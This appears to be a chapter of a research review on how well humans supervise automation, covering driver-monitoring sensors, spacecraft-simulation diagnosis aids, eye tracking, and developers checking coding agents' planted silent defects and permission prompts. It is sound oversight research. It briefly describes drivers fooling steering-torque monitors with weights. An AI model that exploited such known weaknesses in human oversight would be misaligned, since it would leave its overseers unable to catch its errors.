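Some cars can steer and control their own speed but need a driver who watches the road throughout. Many of them check that the driver is there by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A sensor in the steering column registers how much the column twists when something pushes or pulls on the rim. If the torque stays too low for too long, the car gives a warning and may eventually switch the automation off.

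The sensor can't distinguish a hand from anything else that pulls on the wheel. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre. A half-kilogram weight pulls down with about 4.9 newtons, so hanging it from the side of a wheel 37 centimetres across produces about 0.9 newton-metres (4.9 newtons × 0.185 metres). A hand resting there with the same force produces the same torque. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites earlier research in which some Tesla drivers manipulated the steering wheel to feign attention.

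Careful drivers can also fail the test. If a driver rests both hands on opposite sides of the wheel with equal force, the torques cancel out and the sensor registers nothing. If she pulls too hard, the car treats it as an attempt to take over. Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, recruited mainly through online communities. An automated keyword search of the transcripts found ten passages about drivers accidentally switching the automation off with the wrong amount of torque, and six about the automation switching off although the driver was supervising it. These counts are of passages, not drivers, so they don't show how common either problem is.

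A sensor that detects the touch of a hand instead of torque would solve the problem of cancelled forces and be harder to fool with a hanging weight. But a driver can hold the wheel properly while reading a message on her phone, so some cars also use a camera to monitor the driver's gaze. Keeping her hands on the wheel may let the driver take over sooner once she has noticed a problem. But it is weak evidence of attention, much like the biologist's click on "Allow", which shows only that somebody was at the computer.

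## Looking at information without taking it in

The biologist could open the `results` folder, look at the names of her measurement files and still click "Allow" on the deletion without registering what they were. This lapse is hard to detect because every record of where she looked would show a proper check. Manzey and colleagues investigated it in two experiments with their simulated life-support system, in which people have to click on a reading to see it.

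### Supervising a simulated spacecraft

Fifty-six engineering students took part in the first experiment. They learned to diagnose and manage every fault the system could produce in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all of them passed a test on it. On the second day, each supervised the system for five 40-minute blocks. When an alarm announced a fault, they had to find the cause and send the right repair order. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so they always had to divide their attention between the readings and other tasks.

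The experimenters randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14. One group worked without help throughout. The other three had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault in the second, third and fourth blocks. One version gave only the diagnosis, another added a list of actions to take, and the most automated carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed them. The students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the experimenters had told them to check its diagnoses before starting a repair. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, then misdiagnosed one at the end of the fourth block.

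### Two measures of checking

Manzey and colleagues measured checking in two main ways. One was the time from the alarm to the first repair order, which is easy to record but includes everything the student did in between. Students with the most automated version of the aid took an average of 21 seconds to send the correct order, compared with about 28 seconds for those with the other two versions. Manzey and colleagues attribute the faster responses to less checking. But these students only had to confirm a plan, while the others had to choose the repair from a menu, so part of the difference may be due to less clicking.

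The other measure was the share of the necessary readings that a student opened before sending the order. A student who opened three of the four necessary readings scored 75 per cent, no matter how many other readings she opened. For the most complex faults, the score also counted the interventions needed to confirm the diagnosis.

While the aid was working correctly, students completed an average of 93.5 per cent of the necessary steps, and this did not clearly change over the three blocks. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, a sensible way to save effort without weakening the check. They completed 91 per cent of the steps for the hardest faults, compared with 98 per cent for the easiest, mainly because students with the most automated aid tended to open the readings but leave out the interventions.

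Most students were clearly opening most of the readings they needed, but an average of 93.5 per cent still leaves room for missed errors. If every fault had required four readings, students could have averaged this while skipping one of the four in about a quarter of their checks, and the skipped reading might have been the one that exposed an error.

### The first wrong diagnosis

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were enough to identify it. The aided students also had the skill to diagnose faults, since they had correctly diagnosed between 81 and 86 per cent of them in the first block, before they had the aid. The groups are small, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference. Six, seven and five students in the three aided groups accepted the wrong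 diagnosis, so the type of aid made no clear difference.

The aid still improved the students' diagnoses overall. They got nearly all of the other 18 faults right, while the unaided group got about 91 per cent right. Over all 19 faults, students averaged about 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without it. Whether the aid is worth using depends on whether the fault it gets wrong does more damage than the faults it helps people get right.

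Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not completed the check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who made the error did not complete a clearly smaller share of the necessary steps than those who avoided it. Manzey's students opened nearly everything, so the click log was of little use in distinguishing those who caught the error from those who missed it. The log was more useful in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, because most students there did not open the decisive drug entry when the warnings were wrong.

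When the aid was right, the students who caught its error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed the error kept opening the readings, as they had learned to do, but no longer paid attention to what the readings showed.

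That comparison covers all 18 students who made the error, including the seven who had not finished checking, so it does not show how fast the other 11 went, although the inference is about them. Also, a student who slows down has probably noticed a conflict, but one who keeps to the usual pace may have missed it, or may have noticed it and dismissed it at once because she trusted the aid. Manzey and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive and ran a second experiment to find out what such students knew.

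### Stopping the simulation to ask

The second experiment had 88 engineering students, all with the most automated aid. It ended with a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. A questionnaire then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis. By comparing their answers with the click log, the experimenters could assign each of them to one of three causes:

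| Necessary readings opened | Report of the readings | Cause of the error | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Not needed to classify the error | Incomplete check | 6 |
| All | Wrong or incomplete | Looking without seeing | 4 |
| All | Correct | Discounting the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right. The reading they had opened showed a much lower flow. The fourth student could not recall how two of the readings related. The student who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis anyway.

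Four of the five students who opened everything and still made the error failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with only four of the 77 who caught the error. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the same experiment with the same 88 students, so it is not a second confirmation.

Half of the students had already seen one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen one before (the paper reports 4.5 and 20.4 per cent). The difference is only just statistically significant, and would not have been if the split had been three and eight.

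A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more common. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 made the error after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 made it after 20. Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors after the longer run, but these numbers are too small to show that a long run of success is harmless.

Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But throughout the longer sessions, these students opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for those who had not experienced a failure. A questionnaire about trust would therefore not have detected the lasting change in how they checked.

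### How far the evidence goes

Neither experiment tracked where the students looked. After clicking on a reading, a student could have looked at the carbon dioxide field instead, in which case she missed the reading because she didn't look at it, not because she looked without taking it in. An eye tracker could have shown whether she looked, as it did for the pilots in the study by Sarter and colleagues who looked at the mode display without understanding it.

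Poor recall might also be due to forgetting. The questionnaire came immediately, so there was little time to forget, but the students who caught the error had noticed something surprising and thought about it, which makes a reading easier to remember. A student who accepted the diagnosis might have read the low nitrogen flow correctly but failed to connect it with the diagnosis. When the questionnaire asked about the flow, she might then have inferred her answer from the diagnosis. The three wrong answers about nitrogen flow fit this explanation as well as they fit inattention.

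The distinction affects how to prevent the error. A larger display might help a student who never took in the number. If she took it in but did not see that it contradicted the diagnosis, showing the expected flow next to the actual one might help more.

The experiment also can't show how common looking without seeing is. Four of 11 is 36 per cent, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent. The overall error rate varies widely too. Among students who had not met a failure before, 43 per cent made the error in the first experiment and about 20 per cent in the second, possibly because students in the second had an extra practice session and had to pass a 45-minute test run to take part. Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20 and 75 per cent of participants made the error in earlier experiments with the same kind of task.

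The click logs support a more limited conclusion that does not depend on anyone's memory. Across the two experiments, 29 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every reading needed to reject it. An auditor who checked only whether the students had opened the evidence would have found nothing wrong with more than half of the bad approvals.

### Gorillas in lung scans

Manzey and colleagues compare their result to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. In a well-known demonstration, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of five patients' lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average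 nodule, into the last scan.

Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, though an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 24 could see it when the researchers showed them the image afterwards, so it was not too faint to see.

This experiment recorded gaze, which the life-support experiments did not, but the radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla. People search efficiently partly by ignoring whatever doesn't resemble their target. The students opened the nitrogen reading specifically to find out the flow. Missing that number is stranger than missing a gorilla, and the radiologists' result does not show how often it happens.

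Other experiments have used unexpected objects that do matter. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of the phenomenon in radiology, some of which used a medical finding, such as a large breast mass, as the unexpected object. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and asked whether it was safe to drive there. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and over half did not report an adult or child standing near it.

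A child running towards the road is clearly a decisive cue for that judgment. But people can make only about five fixations in 1.5 seconds, so some may never have looked at the child. An overseer with no time limit for reading a permission prompt should do better if she takes the time.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

A person can also look at something, recognise it and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees on a closed track. Each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed another car at about 70 kilometres an hour. Drivers had to supervise the car and intervene if necessary. After half an hour, the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane about three seconds before the driver's car would reach it.

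The car braked by itself in the first experiment but not in the other two, where 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. Sixty of the 76 had received half an hour of training, which included a warning that the car would not detect objects on the road, and 16 of those 60 crashed. Half of the 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without reminders.

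Victor and colleagues describe the drivers as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle. This is accurate for the second experiment, in which all five drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the road for the last five seconds. But in the third experiment, six of the 16 who crashed had glanced away during that time, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Looking away may therefore have contributed to some of the crashes.

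Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment gave another explanation, saying they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. Many had expected the car to handle the obstacle. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have cited trust to explain a crash that had other causes. Pipkorn, Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that drivers with high trust responded later. Their study also had 76 drivers in the same scenario, apparently the same people, so it adds detail about timing but no independent result.

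These drivers mostly failed at a later step than the students who misreported the nitrogen flow. They took in the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. Their error resembles discounting, except that an obstacle ahead does not contradict the belief that the car will brake. Drivers see that the belief is wrong only when the car fails to brake, and by then they may have no time to react. The biologist has more time because the agent waits for her answer.

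The crash rate on real roads could be lower. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, two members of the test team rode with them, and a garbage bag or an inflatable car is not very frightening to hit. Some who crashed in the second experiment said they had assumed a collision would be harmless. Volvo's employees may also trust a Volvo more than other drivers would.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a similar gap between looking and acting in a driving simulator. Drivers supervising Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed, responded to hazards later and came closer to a collision than drivers who steered for themselves. But the two groups did not differ consistently in how soon they first looked at the hazard. Judged only by their first looks, they would have seemed equally prepared.

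### When the mind is elsewhere

Someone may open a reading and fail to take it in because she is thinking about something unrelated to the task, which psychologists call mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people spent between 24 and 60 per cent of their time mind wandering. Supervising a reliable machine is often monotonous, easy, familiar and long, and each of these makes mind wandering more common.

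Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to landing in a simulator. At set moments, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots thought more about unrelated matters when more of the flying was automated and they didn't need to interact with the system. They tended not to use the time automation freed up to plan the rest of the flight.

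People whose minds wander while reading understand less of the text and react less to its difficult passages. Smallwood and colleagues have proposed that mind-wandering leads to more mind-wandering, because a reader who has taken in less understands less of the next passage, which then holds her attention less well. Something similar could happen to the biologist over a long session. If she misses what the agent did at one prompt, the next prompt is harder to follow, and she is more tempted to think about her article.

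Nobody asked Manzey's students what they were thinking about, so mind wandering is only a possible cause of their errors. Their side tasks could also have caused them. A student trying to remember when to record the carbon dioxide level might have missed the nitrogen flow even though her mind was on her work.

It is also unclear whether mind wandering causes complacency or results from it. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that operators who trust a system may put less effort into monitoring it, which leaves their minds free to wander. They acknowledge that mind wandering could also come first and make complacency more likely.

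Expectation might produce the same error in someone who is paying attention to the task. After the readings have confirmed many diagnoses, a student expects them to confirm the next one. She may glance at the flow meter, see roughly what she expected and move on without reading the number. This would explain why three students reported the flow that the diagnosis implied, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

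### Telling seeing from looking

To find out whether someone took in what she looked at, researchers need a response that depends on the cue's content, unlike a click or a fixation.

#### Extra time on contradictions

The slowing that Manzey and colleagues found depends on the content. A researcher could test for it in the biologist by planting some prompts in which the folder's contents conflict with her request and comparing the time she spends on them with her usual time. If she normally spends two seconds on a list of files but six on a list that contains her measurements, she has probably noticed them. People in Sun and colleagues' fact-checking experiment showed a similar pattern.

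Measuring decision time works better for a set of decisions than for a single one, since any one pause may have another cause. The researcher learns little from a quick refusal, because the overseer may have recognised the problem immediately. If she approves the command quickly, she may have missed the conflict or dismissed it, and the researcher would have to ask her which.

#### Immediate recall

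Manzey and colleagues did question their students in the second life-support experiment, and the results suggest how to choose the questions. If the agent calls the folder's contents "temporary test output", the biologist can answer "test files" without having read anything. A better question is about a detail she could not guess from the agent's explanation, such as the date of the oldest file. Even an attentive overseer would forget some such details, so the researcher should ask the same question after harmless prompts to measure normal forgetting. Manzey and colleagues lacked that measure because they questioned their students only after the wrong diagnosis at the end.

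A researcher could test whether someone has read a text by putting something odd in it, without asking about a particular fact. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) had physicians interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A researcher could similarly add an irrelevant sentence to the agent's explanation and see whether the biologist mentions it. But as with the gorilla, she might read everything relevant and skip the rest. The misplaced finding is a fairer test than the quotation because it at least concerns the subject.

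#### Pupils and brain activity

Pupils widen slightly when people think hard or see something surprising. In 1966, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed that pupils widen as people hold more digits in memory and narrow as they report them. If the biologist's pupils widen when a file list contradicts her request, but not when it matches, she has probably registered the difference. Most eye trackers measure pupil size. But light affects pupils much more than thought does, so a switch from a dark terminal to a white folder window could hide the response. The response also takes a second or so to develop, and by then she may be looking at something else.

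Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's response to an unexpected event within about a third of a second. The response to any one event is small compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers usually average over many events to see it. The average could show whether a group of overseers tends to register contradictions, but would seldom show whether the biologist registered this one.

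Electrodes can also pick up alpha waves, a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment in which alpha waves at the back of the head were stronger while people's minds wandered, and other research suggests that alpha waves accompany reduced processing of sensory input. A rise in alpha waves just before an approval might therefore indicate that the overseer was not taking in the screen. But alpha waves also increase when people deliberately turn their attention inward. The biologist might show the same rise while trying to remember what she keeps in `results`, which is what she should be thinking about.

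## How developers check the work of coding agents

A developer who uses a coding agent has to approve individual commands and, when the agent finishes, decide whether to keep the code it wrote. To make that decision, she has to think of what might be wrong with the code and then find a way to check.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In each task, the participant had to get an agent to write one function. The screen showed the requirements, a code editor, a chat with the agent and an area for trying out the code on examples. The agent wrote its changes directly into the file. Before handing the code over, participants had to run automatic checks on it, and it had to pass. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

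Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks and saw their results for the first round before starting the second. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another, it contained a silent defect, a planted error that the automatic checks did not detect. In the remaining task, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

The researchers logged what participants typed, what they ran and what they asked the agent. Smart glasses recorded their gaze, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. The researchers could then compare perceived, behavioural and effective oversight in the same people.

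### A refund that disappears

One task asked for a function that calculates each member's total from a list of charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. If a member had an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the function returned $50 instead of zero.

A test can expose this error only if it includes a refund. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, and testing a cancelled charge, which is also part of the task, would not, because the faulty code handles cancellations correctly. In the threshold p × d × L > c, d is zero for a test without a refund, however long the test takes. A participant could also ask the agent to check its own code, but that request doesn't specify what to look for.

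Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks, the best result for any of the six defects. They did worst on a function that merges overlapping classes in a room's timetable. The code contained `<=` where it needed `<`, so it merged a class that ended at ten with one that began at ten. Only one participant in 12 fixed this. Participants could find the error with a test only if they thought to try a class that began exactly when another ended.

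Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The count is 71 rather than 72 because one participant did nothing on the last task. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so a different choice of defects could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

### Where the checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required run. In 40 they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the planted defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. Two other fixes came about differently. The paper's text attributes both to reading and editing the code, but the caption of its flow diagram attributes one to a generic check and the other to reading the code.

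| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Examined a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

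In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed it. In the life-support experiments, by contrast, more than half of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it. The students only had to open readings they already knew about, while the programmers had to invent a test that would show the defect.

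These numbers may overstate the difference. The faulty line was in the editor the whole time, and a participant could have read it but missed the error or failed to understand it. A log of tests and messages would not show this. Whether a check counts as generic or relevant is also partly a matter of judgment. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, the two researchers agreed 75 per cent of the time.

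In interviews afterwards, one participant said that when the tests and the required checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another had copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, without working out what those cases were. A participant who did better looked for what the supplied example left untested, and noticed that it didn't check whether the function ignored capital letters, as the requirements said it should. The participant tested this, and the function failed.

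### Confidence and time

Participants missed 43 defects, and in 34 of those cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. These are not necessarily the same 34 tasks in which participants had no evidence of the defect. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect, so a manager who asked developers how sure they were would learn very little about which code to inspect again.

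Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. They averaged 4.1 for fixed defects and 3.5 for missed ones. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough in the task where they succeeded. Comparisons between participants were of little use because people use the scale differently. Participants also gave the ratings at the end of each task, so finding a bug may have led them to rate their checking as more thorough.

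Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. These times cover the whole task, so the extra five minutes must include some of the work of repairing the defect and testing the repair. The difference does not by itself show that slower checking catches more errors.

The typing records show that participants spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43 per cent when they missed it. Multiplying these averages by the average durations gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing and 4.1 minutes of typing when they fixed it, against 2.5 and 3.3 minutes when they missed it. Participants therefore probably spent most of the extra time on something other than typing a repair. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, but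 they could also have been waiting for the agent to make the repair and then reading the new version. A better measure would be the time from the agent's first answer to the first sign that the participant had noticed the defect, which the researchers could calculate from their time-stamped logs.

Time spent is also a poor predictor of performance when the tasks differ. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task with the refund error, less than on any other task, and did best on it. They spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, and nearly all of them missed the error.

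### What the glasses recorded

Neither eye movements nor watch data reliably separated fixed defects from missed ones. On average, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed a defect (147 against 167), and fewer and shorter jumps between fixations. But these averages mix different people, and some people's eyes move more than others'. Among the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other, the differences in jumps were no longer clear, and the difference in fixations reversed, with about seven more per minute in the successful task.

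These gaze measures describe how participants' eyes moved, not where they looked. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports areas of interest, so we can't tell whether participants who missed the refund error had looked at the refund requirement, or whether those who fixed it had gone back to the description more often. Where participants looked could still be informative, despite the negative result for fixations per minute.

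Eye-tracking glasses would probably have been enough to answer the question about the requirements, because the description and the code each cover a large area. But they are too imprecise to show whether someone looked at the `<=` operator.

### Failures that prompt closer checks

Visible failures seem to make people more careful, at least briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One success was apparently enough to restore their trust in the agent.

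The evidence for this is thin. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six participants, who all did the tasks in the same order. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for some tasks being harder than others, but one more success in the smaller group would make it much less convincing. The paper's totals also disagree by one success. The 12 and 1 successes in the two groups add up to 13, but the paper reports that participants fixed 40 per cent of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14.

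Participants did about equally well on silent defects that came before a visible failure, fixing 39 per cent of them. That comparison can't show whether visible failures help participants fix silent defects, because it seems to count only failures within the same round, and by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

The change between the rounds was larger. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen their results. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, but they clearly got better at recognising problems. In the first round, they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 tasks where they had produced evidence of it, and in 19 of 20 such tasks in the second.

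One participant said they checked more thoroughly after an unexpected failure in the first round made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. Developers at work seldom get such quick feedback, because a silent defect may not cause trouble until months after they approve the code.

Participants who rated themselves as more skilled in Python also fixed a larger share of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the order is what one would expect if people need to understand code to check it. Experience with AI agents had no clear link with success. Frequent use may teach people how to get work out of agents without teaching them how to find errors in that work.

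### What developers say they do

Laboratory tasks with planted errors reveal little about how developers divide their attention over a working week. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who had used coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Much of what these developers described happens before the agent writes any code. They forbid certain actions, draft a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces that are easier to test.

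The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed its log. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the pieces of work were small, so the developers could wait for the result. The researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025 and note that longer, more complex tasks may require a different approach.

Reviewing the finished code was difficult for two reasons. The developers had not written it, so they needed more time to understand it. And whenever they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to read everything again, because it might have changed other parts as well. They coped with the help of four shortcuts:

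- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanation or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Each of these practices saves time but can miss a silent defect. A plan may correctly include subtracting refunds from the total while the code ignores them. Several of the developers pointed out that tests are only as good as the cases they include. Skimming can reveal a function that doesn't belong, but is unlikely to reveal a `<=` in the wrong place. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave two agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed, but this helps only to the extent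 that the agents make different mistakes.

The developers used these shortcuts only for some work. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. This roughly matches the checking threshold, since an error in a prototype does much less harm.

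*Let the Agent Do It?* covered permission requests in interviews with 18 software practitioners and then in a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). Only 32 per cent said they check which file a request names, a cue that would be decisive for the biologist, but some who read everything may not have ticked this separately.

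Most respondents said they check riskier requests more carefully. About 77 per cent look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (a higher L in the threshold), and 64 per cent at requests they did not expect (a higher p). Some interviewees also mentioned backups and version control, which make a mistake easier to undo. But a third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described letting the agent generate it, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it.

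In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, whereas the developers Microsoft interviewed rarely monitored one in real time. Both can be true, because a developer who hasn't been watching an agent may still step in when it has obviously been running too long. The survey also took place a year later and offered a list of answers, and it is easier to tick "interrupt when necessary" than to describe an interruption in an interview.

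### How far to believe them

People can report only the lapses they know about, so a survey will count deliberate failures to check better than unnoticed ones. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some knew that they didn't check low-priority work, but others had realised this only after something went wrong. One of them had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that did not exist.

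The answers in *Let the Agent Do It?* are also hard to reconcile with one another. Seventy per cent of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, so at least a fifth claimed to pay close attention without claiming to read carefully. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the planted dangerous commands, though they were different people and had nothing of their own at stake.

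Eye tracking offers a partial check on such claims. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) compared programmers working with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, with programmers working in human pairs. With Copilot, they made about a tenth fewer fixations, and shorter ones, so the paper concludes that they paid less visual attention to the generated code. This is plausible, but working with a person also involves conversation and a different pace, which could change eye movements even if programmers inspected the code equally well. In *AI or Ally?*, Salib and Sharafi (2026) also use eye tracking to compare students' reliance on Copilot and on human peers.

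Developers' beliefs about where code came from also affect how they review it. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked at code for longer and reviewed it differently when it was labeled as written by a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, tested labels for priority and author seniority on code changes that had no AI label. They had 37 students review six changes to an open-source program and decide whether to accept each one. The researchers varied the labels (high or low priority, senior or junior author) independently of the code. Students spent an average of 449 seconds on changes labeled high priority and 406 seconds on those labeled low priority. They also looked more at the tests when the labeled priority was high, and more at the changed code when it was low.

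They accepted 56 per cent of the high-priority changes and 50 per cent of the low-priority ones, a gap that could easily be chance. They judged 70 per cent of the high-priority changes correctly and 63 per cent of the low-priority ones, which is not a clear difference either. The extra 43 seconds may have helped a little, but the experiment was too small to show it.

When asked whether urgency had affected their decisions, 68 per cent of the students said no. Yabesi and colleagues find this lack of awareness surprising, given how much the labels had changed the students' reviewing. But the question was about accepting or rejecting the code, not about whether the label changed where the students looked, so their answer may have been right.

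## How novices and experienced monitors differ

The programmers who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues had planted, but those with more experience of AI agents had no clear advantage. Different kinds of experience may therefore affect oversight differently.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject, such as what the biologist knows about her measurements and about `rm -rf`. Monitoring practice is skill at dividing attention and deciding when to look again, which she might have gained from years of watching laboratory instruments. System familiarity is what she has learned about this particular agent, including where its prompts show the folder name and how often it has been right. Each could plausibly change what she does with a cue:

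| | Where she looks | How soon she reaches the decisive cue | How she reads it | How readily she trusts the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | At what could make the action harmful | Sooner, because she knows what can go wrong | She understands the consequences | Less, if she has an answer of her own |
| Monitoring practice | At what is likely to change, more than at what stands out | Sooner, because she returns to it more often | In shorter looks | Probably little direct effect |
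| System familiarity | At the places where this system has failed before | Sooner, because she knows the layout | She may see what she expects to see | More after successes, less after failures |

Studies often compare "experts" with "novices" who differ in subject knowledge, monitoring practice and familiarity with the particular system. *Expertise in Aviation*, by Wickens and Dehais, begins with Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner without engine power on the Hudson River in 2009. He knew how aircraft glide, had spent decades scanning instruments and was familiar with that cockpit. We can't tell from his success which of these mattered most.

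### Where experienced people look

Novice pilots learn to spread their attention across all the instruments, while experienced pilots have learned which ones matter at each stage of the flight. Bellenkes, Wickens and Kramer, in *Visual scanning and pilot expertise*, tracked the eye movements of 12 novice and 12 expert pilots during a simulated flight with seven segments, each requiring a different combination of changes in heading, altitude and airspeed. The experts looked at most instruments more often but more briefly, and adapted their scanning to the task. They controlled altitude and speed better than the novices, but not heading.

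Brief, frequent looks suit a display that keeps changing, as Senders's rule suggests. Experts can look this way because they read instruments faster than novices do.

Schriver, Morrow, Wickens and Talleur (2008) tested whether expert pilots also attend more to the cues that reveal a failure. Fourteen pilots with more expertise and 14 with less each flew 16 simulated flights, half of which contained a failure that the pilot had to diagnose and act on. The researchers varied how diagnostic the cues were (how clearly they pointed to a particular problem) and whether they were correlated. Falling oil pressure and rising oil temperature, for example, would be correlated if they usually occurred together.

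The more expert pilots generally made faster and more accurate decisions than the less expert ones. Both groups reached correct decisions faster when the cues were more diagnostic, but only the more expert pilots were faster when the cues were correlated, probably because they had learned which cues occur together. Pilots, mainly the more expert ones, spent a larger share of their time looking at the relevant cues when there was a failure. Those who attended more to these cues tended to make more accurate decisions.

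Looking at the cues may have led to better decisions, but a pilot who has already recognised a failure also has a reason to keep looking at the instruments that confirm it. The same ambiguity applies to the intensive-care doctors, who looked more at unsafe advice. Experts' extra attention would be harder to explain as a result of the diagnosis if they looked at the first relevant cue sooner, before doing anything that showed they suspected a failure.

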